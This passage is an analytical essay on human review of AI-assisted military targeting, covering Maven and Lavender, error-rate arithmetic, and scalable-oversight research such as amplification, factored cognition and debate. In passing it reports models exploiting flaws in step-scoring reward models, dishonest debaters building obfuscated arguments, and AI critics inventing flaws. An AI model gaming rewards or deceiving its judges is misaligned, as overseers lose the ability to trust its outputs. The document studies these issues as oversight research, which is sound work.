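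These two figures may measure different things. If a stretch of drone video shows ten trucks, a model that finds eight of them and also draws boxes around ten bushes has found 80 percent of the trucks, but 56 percent of its boxes are wrong. A reader who doesn't know which calculation produced a figure cannot tell how much work the model leaves for the people checking its boxes.

In later tests, the system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from those they were trained on. For example, a model that learns to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly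 in Germany or Russia. The paper recommends that developers test systems under different operating conditions and tell users where performance is poor. So p can change when a unit moves to a new region, even if nobody has altered the software.

The old tests show that accuracy was once poor and varied with terrain, but the programme has since had years to replace the models tested, so the results cannot tell us how accurate Maven was in the Iran war.

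Even a perfect detector would leave p unknown, because a correct detection can lead to an invalid nomination. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but computer vision could not settle the dispute over who was in it.

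Shabibi also examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after its introduction, but this does not show that the software was responsible. The number of strikes and the rules for launching them may also have changed, and the military keeps secret how many strikes Maven supported.

Some of Maven's supporters argue that people make worse mistakes without it. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who believed that earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved the ten civilians killed by a 2021 US strike in Kabul, in which Maven was not used. This is possible, since software can detect a child whom a tired analyst missed. Testing the claim would require comparing the whole process, including p, s and f, for analysts with and without Maven.

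There is even less public evidence on s for Maven. In Manson's book, one officer describes rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That speed may indicate a low s, but an officer looking at clear pictures of tanks might accept just as quickly and be right every time.

### Experiments on people who take a machine's advice

Experiments can measure reliance directly because the researchers know when the advice is wrong. The largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The data come from 2022, so they are mainly of historical interest now that so many people use language models.

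Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then completed ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds per round. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants could change their answer after seeing it.

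Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, and with other characteristics held constant, the chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Participants also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less information.

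Switching is a rough measure of automation bias, because it includes people who were wrong and took good advice. In practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

Three years later, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Kahn and colleagues describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

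The cadets changed a right answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the civilians in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. The cadets also paid more attention to how the adviser was described. They switched answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

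For the cadets, s should be lower than 0.92, the value obtained by subtracting 8.3 percent from 100. A participant who had already misidentified the aircraft, and then heard the same wrong answer from the AI, had no reason to switch. The study does not count this as automation bias, but in target review it would mean an approved invalid target. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent. If they did as well in the test, the cadets would have finished with the right answer in about 69 percent of the trials with wrong advice, and the civilians in about 34 percent. These are rough estimates of s, and probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit. With p at 0.9 and f at 0.05, they give error rates of 3.5 percent for the cadets and 7.2 percent for the civilians. By this calculation, the cadets' advantage comes more from recognising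 aircraft than from resisting the AI's wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine that is right, but acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The figure therefore does not give a usable value for f. The trial counts suggest that it includes trials in which participants were already right and kept their answer. Distrusting a machine that is right can be deadly too, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification.

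The cadets may do better because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suspect, but the study cannot establish this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did were more likely than the civilians to study science or engineering. They were also students answering a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and they took it three years after the civilians did.

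The conditions of the experiment probably favour the reviewer. Participants formed their own view before hearing the machine's, whereas an approver usually opens a folder that is already labelled. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues used to measure bias, the picture also contained the answer, so those rounds could not test for correlated error. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

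That finding complicates the model, because improving the software can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose an upgrade raises p from 0.9 to 0.95, and the reviewers, after months of seeing the system get things right, relax until s falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The error rate among approved targets rises from 2.3 to 2.7 percent. The fall in s is invented for the example, and a small enough fall would still leave the command with a lower error rate than before the upgrade. A command that measured only the software's accuracy could not tell whether the error rate among approved targets had risen or fallen.

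### Two accounts of Lavender

The best-known report of a hurried review is Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told Abraham that a program called Lavender scored almost every resident there from 1 to 100. The program learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for people with similar patterns of communication and behaviour. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

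According to these officers, when Lavender marked a suspected junior militant, the only human check on the identification was whether the person was male. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate review of expected civilian harm came afterwards. B. said officers had checked more at first but stopped when they saw that the system was usually right, as Lyell and Coiera's review would predict.

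The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent, based on a sample that intelligence staff had checked by hand, so p is 0.9. On this account, s is the share of wrongly marked people who were women, since the procedure would not have caught a wrongly marked man. B. said that most mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, so s was probably small. The check would have rejected almost no real militants, so f is near zero. If s was 0.05, 9.5 percent of the approved targets would still have been wrong, compared with 8.2 percent if s was 0.2.

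The value of p may not have stayed at 0.9. B. said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days with too few targets, and that the system began to pick out police and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. If p fell to 0.8 and s stayed at 0.05, about 19 percent of approved targets would have been wrong.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 and Local Call that its AI systems are only "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination" and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a longer statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is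 to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people it may attack. It adds that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

The military gave no review times or rejection rates, so a precise value of s cannot be derived from its account. An analyst who went back to the original intelligence for every name might catch 80 percent of the mistakes that the intelligence could expose. With p at 0.9 and f at 0.05, that would leave an error rate of 2.3 percent. But if Lavender really is only a database, the 10 percent figure may not apply, because analysts would have made the nominations and the mistakes in them.

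The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but they could both be partly true about how officers reviewed its output. The military describes what its directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Kahn and colleagues call the reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the fault would lie more with the threshold commanders set than with officers who failed to check. Abraham's sources also described a policy of accepting errors, but they said the checks were brief as well. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless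 the Israeli military opens its systems to them. For now, the value of 0.05 rests on anonymous but detailed testimony from people who did the work, and the value of 0.8 rests on an assumption about how well analysts follow a written rule.

Even analysts who followed the rule could have missed the mistake that B. called the most common. Suppose a Hamas member gives his phone to his brother, and an analyst spends an hour on the case. If the file consists mainly of that phone's calls, contacts and locations, the analyst will probably reach the same conclusion as the software, and s for this mistake could be close to 0.05. To catch the mistake, the analyst would need evidence from outside the phone's records of who was carrying the phone that week.

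## Breaking a nomination into claims that can be checked

The basic case for decomposition is that it helps analysts notice missing evidence. An analyst who has to decide whether a man is a militant may never think about who was carrying his phone. If the form includes a separate question about who was carrying the phone that week, the analyst will at least notice that the file contains no answer.

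### How alignment researchers split up questions

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on tasks too large for any one person to judge. A human expert, H, breaks a question into subquestions, passes each one to a copy of a model, X, and combines the replies into an answer. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies. Developers use this imitator in place of H to generate many more questions and answers, and X learns from these to give the combined answer directly.

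At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X then learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can use those to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers that an enormous team of copies of H would give.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five puzzles. In one, a rule sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and X must work out where an item ends up after, say, 40 moves. This can be split into finding where the item is after 20 moves and then where 20 more would take it. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and they acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks. They thought it likely that people could, and gave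 the example of a proposed transit system, where copies of X would separately estimate costs, usage and risks, and a person would weigh the results. They also hoped that a person could answer questions about a hundred-page document without reading it all, by splitting each question until every piece depended on a few isolated facts. An approver would like to be able to check an eighty-page target folder in the same way.

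The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only a small part of it, an approach called factored cognition. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, then backed the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

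Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent, but it picked the passing threshold after seeing the results. At another threshold, it accepted 12 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones. If target reviewers performed like this on 1,000 nominations, 900 of them valid, 1.1 percent of the targets they approved would be invalid at the first threshold and 7.4 percent at the second. They would reject about half of the valid ones either way. Film reviews are a poor guide to the actual numbers in target review, but the gap between the two error rates shows how risky it can be to choose a threshold in advance.

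In eight of the nine false claims that got through, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None established that the politics were what pleased the reviewer, who was excited about the film's artistic take on history. The same mistake is easy to make with the compound. A judge may check that trucks arrive at night, that two men mention "the store", and that the database lists weapons storage, without noticing that nobody has seen a rocket.

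The best results for checking single steps come from mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label individual steps in solutions written by a language model, and collected 800,000 labels. They used the labels to train a reward model, a model that scores another model's work. It scored each solution by estimating the probability that each step was correct and multiplying these probabilities. When it chose among many attempts at each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent, against 63.8 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers. Step labels help because they show exactly where a solution went wrong, and because they can identify faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right.

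Later work has found limits to scoring individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly against step scores can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when a model takes actions instead of solving equations, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Target review has the same difficulty, because a trained person can tell whether a line of algebra follows from the one before but has no comparable test for "these trucks are probably carrying rockets".

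### The compound as eight claims

The statement "this compound is a lawful target" can be split into at least eight factual claims.

| Claim | Who could check it | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Location: the coordinates are those of the compound in the reports | An imagery analyst who did not write the folder | A new satellite or drone image |
| Phone call: "the store" means this compound | A linguist and a signals analyst | The original recording and the callers' locations |
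| Present use: the group keeps rockets there now | A drone crew, or an officer with a source in the town | Recent pictures of rockets, or a witness |
| Date: somebody observed this use within the command's age limit | The approver | The dates of the original observations |
| Protection: nobody uses the compound as a school, clinic or other protected place | Staff who keep the no-strike list | Local maps, school registers, aid agencies |
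| People inside: no civilians live or work within the wall | Analysts who watch drone video | Several days and nights of video |
| Neighbours: the folder gives the right number of people in the four houses | Collateral damage staff | Video from the planned hour of attack, housing records |
| Weapon: the chosen weapon would leave the houses standing | A weapons specialist | Test data and the construction of the houses |

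Present use is the hardest claim to check, because it may require someone to see inside the site. The easiest is the date when somebody last observed the site, which may be years before a clerk last edited the entry. An approver can simply ask for that date and needs no special training to understand the reply. The date matters because an outdated record reportedly contributed to the strike in Minab.

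The location needs its own check even if every other claim is sound. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes between deciding that a class of people or objects is lawful to attack, classifying a particular person or object as a member of that class, and finding and identifying that person or object on the ground. He argues that the legal duty to verify applies at every stage. In his example, staff carefully establish that a factory is a lawful target, but the pilots attack from so high that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories.

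Even with all eight answers, the commander has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Christiano and colleagues expected the same in their transit system example, where the person who combines the answers has to make value judgements about costs, benefits and acceptable risks.

The nomination is correct as written only if all eight claims are true. (If civilians do live inside the wall, an attack might still be lawful, but the estimate of harm would be wrong.) Suppose each claim is 98 percent likely to be true and the errors are independent. The probability that all eight are true is then 0.98 to the eighth power, or about 85 percent. An approver who is nearly certain of every line should expect about one such nomination in seven to contain a mistake. If each claim is 96 percent likely to be true, the probability that all eight are true drops to 72 percent. To be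 98 percent sure of the whole nomination, the approver would need to be about 99.7 percent sure of each claim. Few people can judge probabilities that finely, and Ought's judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

The calculation changes when claims share a source. Suppose the database label "weapons storage" is the only evidence for three of the claims: that rockets are there now, that nobody uses the place as a school or clinic, and that no civilians are inside. These claims are then right or wrong together, so they count as one check. The nomination has six separate ways to be wrong instead of eight, and confidence in the whole rises to 89 percent, but only if the label is 98 percent reliable. If the entry is several years old and only 80 percent reliable, confidence falls to 72 percent. A reviewer who sees a tick beside each of the three claims may not realise that they all depend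 on one old entry.

Shared sources are a bigger problem when several reports are supposed to confirm the same claim. Suppose three reports place rockets in the compound, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the reports are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 percent. If the second and third were copied from the first, it is 20 percent.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the same problem in assessments of whether an AI system is safe. The studies behind such an assessment often share methods, assumptions and models, so their errors are correlated, and the overall conclusion can be badly wrong even if no individual study is. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing ways of decomposing hard questions will be enough, because none has a good method for combining correlated evidence. In target review,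 a partial remedy would be to write the original observation beside each claim that depends on it, and to count each observation once. Analysts already have to cite their sources, so much of this information should be in the folder.

### Evidence that loses its meaning in pieces

Some evidence means little until somebody looks at all of it together. One of Ought's film reviews spent a paragraph describing the small humiliations that a film's heroine suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole was positive about the film, but no single sentence conveyed much about its quality, so the expert could not easily support a true claim with short quotations. The trucks at the compound could pose the same problem. Two trucks at the gate on any one night could belong to a grocer. If trucks came only on the nights before rocket attacks, that would be strong evidence, but a reviewer shown one night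 at a time would not see the pattern. It is better to treat the pattern as a single claim and test that, for example by counting how many ordinary warehouses in the area had deliveries on the same nights.

Splitting a question can also leave out the part that matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a language model break questions into subtasks and answer them. People reviewed the results and supplied their own answers where the model's confidence was low, and the model then combined everything into a final answer. On the questions the model was least sure about, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points for long stories, 18 for a difficult academic exam and 10 for factual questions that required searching. It did not improve accuracy on three tests of whether an AI system was being deceptive. Each of these figures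 rests on about 30 questions or fewer, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Xu and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation for the failure, which is that the subtasks dealt with what a conversation was about and left out whether the AI was acting deceptively. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two open problems: which tasks can usefully be split, and how to keep the original question in view.

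Software that split up the compound nomination could make the same mistake. It might have analysts check whether the coordinates are accurate, whether the function code matches the database and how many trucks came in March. They could answer all three questions correctly without anyone asking whether the place is a grocer's.

Statistical scores are harder still to take apart. Wolf calls the features behind a system like Lavender "composite proxy features". Changing phones or addresses often does not make anyone a lawful target, and each is only weakly associated with membership of an armed group, but many such features together may be strongly associated with it. In his illustration, a person with all ten features has a 90 percent probability of belonging to the group. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 percent, depending on which is missing. The weight of each feature therefore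 depends on the others, and a real system would probably use more features and combine them in a far more complicated way.

A reviewer could correctly confirm all ten features for each person on such a list and still approve an attack on a civilian one time in ten, because the errors lie in the inference from the features to membership. Wolf thinks a person probably could not retrace that inference in the time available. He suggests measuring how often the system marks people who are not members, and having the reviewer check something the system has not already used. The reported check that a person on Lavender's list was male is an example, though a very weak one. This approach keeps the score as a single claim with a measured error rate and adds separate claims from other sources.

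### Arguments in which no single step looks wrong

Decomposition can also fail when somebody splits a question in a way that hides the error. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people on physics questions, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer. Both debaters knew the argument contained a mistake, but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

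Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number set as a challenge in cryptography. Quick tests prove that it has prime factors but don't reveal them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two subclaims: that there is no factor below some number X, and that there is none above it. At least one must be false, but an honest opponent can't reliably say which, because doing so would let them factor the number, which is far too hard. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits the range again, and almost every piece the judge inspects is true.

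This example is easy to spot because searching through ranges looks nothing like a normal proof. The misleading physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build a misleading argument, the debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, either the answer is right or the argument contains several false but useful assumptions. Barnes and Christiano believed that this could be an important limit on iterated amplification as well as debate. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, so length alone does not reveal dishonesty. They concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many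 flaws to overturn it.

A target folder can end up in this state without anybody being dishonest. If it contains 200 entries that all matter and each is 99.5 percent reliable, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 percent, yet a reviewer who checks ten at random will probably find nothing wrong. A reviewer who knows the region may be fairly sure that the place is not a rocket store, because a rocket store would have guards, but be unable to name the faulty entry. Under the vetting rules, an agency that votes to "nonconcur" has to give reasons, and a specific error makes a better reason than a general suspicion, even a well-founded one.

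*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the doubter no longer has to find the flaw. One system, Alice, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, Bob, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the small claim that remains. Alice scores points when she correctly identifies an error in Bob's probabilities.

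Suppose Alice offers eight subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each a one-in-eight chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only an eighth, and she gains little. If she hides the flaw among eight more subclaims in the next round, his estimate is off by about a sixty-fourth. Under the original rules, Bob would probably have challenged the wrong subclaim and lost.

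An honest Alice is sure of winning only if she knows the correct answer to every subclaim she uses and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ times ε, where a small ρ means a stable argument. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier, faulty definition of stability.) The method rejects an unstable argument even if it is true. Bob's guarantee against a dishonest Alice does not depend on these two conditions, but it holds on average over many questions, and he may need somewhat more computing power than she has. The theory also assumes that the human verdict at the end is correct.

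The eight claims about the compound are about as unstable as they can be, because a mistake in any of them makes the nomination wrong. Here ρ is 8, so 2 percent doubt about each claim allows up to 16 percent doubt about the whole. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes checking laborious. If two-thirds of the papers in a field are said to support a finding when most do not, at least a quarter of the supposed supporters must be misreported, so a few random checks will probably expose the error. If the claim is that 50 out of 99 papers support it, one misreported paper can overturn the result, and somebody has to check all 50. An approver can check all eight claims. But if each depends on eight further claims, and each of those on eight more, there are 512 at the bottom, and a random check has only a 1 in 512 chance of finding a single false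 one. Independent sightings of rockets would make the claim about present use much more robust, because one mistaken witness would no longer overturn it.

Li and colleagues also strengthen the guarantee. In their version, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and otherwise he picks a subclaim to examine. An honest Bob has a very high chance of winning against any particular false claim, not just on average. That suits an approver better, since each decision concerns one strike. Neither method helps when Alice does not know the answer, and the analysts who nominated the compound may not know what is behind its main door.

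Target review could still borrow from this method by having agencies give a probability for each claim instead of a single vote. The command that wants the strike would then have to choose which doubts it considered unjustified and produce evidence against them. A reviewer with a well-founded suspicion would no longer need to find the faulty page. But a reviewer could also block any target by giving every claim a low probability. In a debate, Alice's points for exposing bad estimates prevent this, but a command could expose them only if it later found out what was inside the buildings.

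### Target folders and damage estimates as decompositions

Armed forces split nominations into parts long before AI researchers became interested in the method. A US target folder has separate entries, and each vetting agency checks them within its own discipline. This resembles Ought's experiment, except that it uses specialists instead of volunteers. Separate entries also give a lawyer or commander something specific to question, which a single score does not.

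The US method for estimating collateral damage is an even clearer example of decomposition, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide into five levels. At the first, staff confirm that they have identified the target and look for civilian or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects. At the next three, they work out whether a more precise weapon, or a different fuse or angle of attack, would keep those buildings out of range. If some would still be in range, staff use the fifth level to estimate casualties from the type and size of the buildings and the number of people likely to be in them at that time of day. They can stop at any level where they find that the risk is low. Much of this suits step-by-step checking, because engineers can test what a bomb does to a brick wall and another trained person can repeat the calculation.

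Both procedures are weaker at checking a source that several steps rely on. Staff use the old label "weapons storage" to fill in the compound's function in the folder and to help justify its military significance, and the label gives them little reason to look for shoppers inside when they estimate the harm. An error in the label could therefore go unnoticed in three entries and an otherwise faultless calculation. The agencies' votes do not reveal this, because no agency has the job of counting how many entries depend on the same record. The approver has to combine the entries, usually from a short brief that may not list the sources.

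The folder's headings are also written as if the place is a target. They cover what the compound does for the armed group, but not the best innocent explanation of the trucks, or the evidence that a rocket store should produce and this one has not. Ought's judges overlooked missing evidence most often, and they too were checking steps that someone else had laid out. A command could add a line for missing evidence to every folder and have someone who had no part in the nomination fill it in.

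## Having a critic argue against the nomination

A critic could do much more than note what evidence is missing from a folder. It would look for reasons the nomination might be wrong and present them to the approver. Alignment researchers have tried using AI systems in this role, either as a critic whose comments the judge reads before deciding or as one of the two sides in a debate. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. Ordinary target review resembles consultancy because the people who write the folder generally believe the place is a target.

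### Why refuting a lie may be easier than telling one

Irving and colleagues based debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An honest opponent needs to find only one flaw in a story that the liar has to keep consistent under questioning. In one of their examples, two systems advise someone on a holiday, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to think of either point and only has to judge whether the reply is sound.

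If the compound is really a grocer's, a critic can challenge the claim that it holds rockets in many ways. One clear picture of shoppers carrying out sacks of flour would seriously weaken that claim, if the critic can get one. But the claim about lying doesn't cover careless objections. A critic who suggests that families may be sheltering in a cellar has raised a doubt that nobody can refute from the air. An approver who gave way to every such doubt would reject valid targets along with invalid ones.

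Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent when two debaters chose the pixels, one defending the right digit and the other a wrong one. The debaters could not alter the pixels they revealed.

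### Judges who see only quotations

An approver who can't open the original intelligence is much like a judge who can't read the text under discussion. Julian Michael and colleagues studied such judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Two people read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a human judge picked an answer without seeing the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed the quotations were genuine. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time.

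Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues traced 46 percent of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52 percent of the errors in consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill should reduce honest debaters' mistakes, but it would also make consultants better at obscuring evidence. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at either task.

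*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used language models as the debaters, again with a hidden story and checked quotations. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, against 60 percent for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy. This eases the worry that persuasive models will mislead people, at least when both sides are persuasive and the judge can trust the quotations.

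In these experiments, half of the positions that debaters or consultants defended were wrong. To see what such results might mean for target review, suppose that 900 of 1,000 nominations are valid, as before, and that judges are equally accurate on valid and invalid ones.

| Human judges | Accuracy | Invalid targets approved | Valid targets approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 40 | 540 | 6.9% |
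| Consultancy (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 26 | 666 | 3.8% |
| Debate (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 16 | 756 | 2.1% |
| Debate (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 12 | 792 | 1.5% |

Debate would reduce the number of wrong targets approved and keep some valid ones that consultancy would reject. Even so, the most accurate judges would reject 108 valid targets. Real approvers, who know that most nominations are valid, would probably reject fewer targets, both valid and wrong.

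The arithmetic leaves out a difference between these experiments and target review. The experiments ask about a story whose text determines the answers, so a genuine quotation from it is reliable evidence, but a genuine quotation from a target folder can still be false about the compound. If software confirmed that the database says "weapons storage", the approver might trust the label more, although the confirmation shows only that somebody once typed it. The experiments are good evidence that debate can make up for a lack of access to the file, but they provide no evidence about errors in the file itself.

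### Judges who can see the whole problem

Many alignment researchers think hiding the story from the judge is a poor stand-in for a gap in ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* calls it an artificial barrier and points out that, once the barrier is removed, debate can do worse than asking the judge directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped less when the text was visible, and they take this as a sign that some of the gains came from finding evidence and not from checking it better. But an approver without clearance for the intercepted call faces a real barrier, and needs a critic mostly to find evidence.

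A different experiment fits the case of an approver who has the evidence but can't interpret it. In a study by Elasky and colleagues, one model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which was given both the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. The study used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles, all of which a computer could mark.

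They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where debate helped, most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. If a critic produced a similar gain in target review, raising the share of invalid nominations a reviewer catches from 80 to 88 percent, the error rate among approved targets would fall from 2.3 to 1.4 percent.

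The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling the answers apart, and the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic was present, summarising its objection as if it were testimony. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

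The same thing could easily happen on an approver's screen. Suppose a critic objects that nobody has observed the compound for six years. The approver can open the record and check the date, or can write "age of intelligence noted" and approve the strike, which leaves the objection on file but unchecked.

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so that judges saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening position. The judges did just as well. If this carries over to target review, a command could get most of the benefit from one written objection, without making the approver read several rounds of argument. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals may still matter when developers use debate to train models. They also cite other work in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws.

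The study by Carro and colleagues is closer to target approval in one respect, because its judges were people. They asked participants about ten scientific and technical developments that few outsiders know well, such as mirror life, and analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments. In the basic version, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

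Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but did not really change in the consultancy condition, where it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. With two options to choose from, 57.6 percent is still not far above guessing, and nobody should approve strikes on that basis. The improvement matters more than the level because it shows that hearing the other side can sway people who start with the wrong idea. An approver who has just read the label "weapons storage" also starts with an idea of what the target is, and that idea may be wrong.

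Participants who started out less confident gained more from the debate. This is a problem for target review, where officers become confident after seeing the software get things right for months. When Carro and colleagues asked participants about a related subtopic after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. A debate about one compound might therefore do little to improve the approver's judgment of another.

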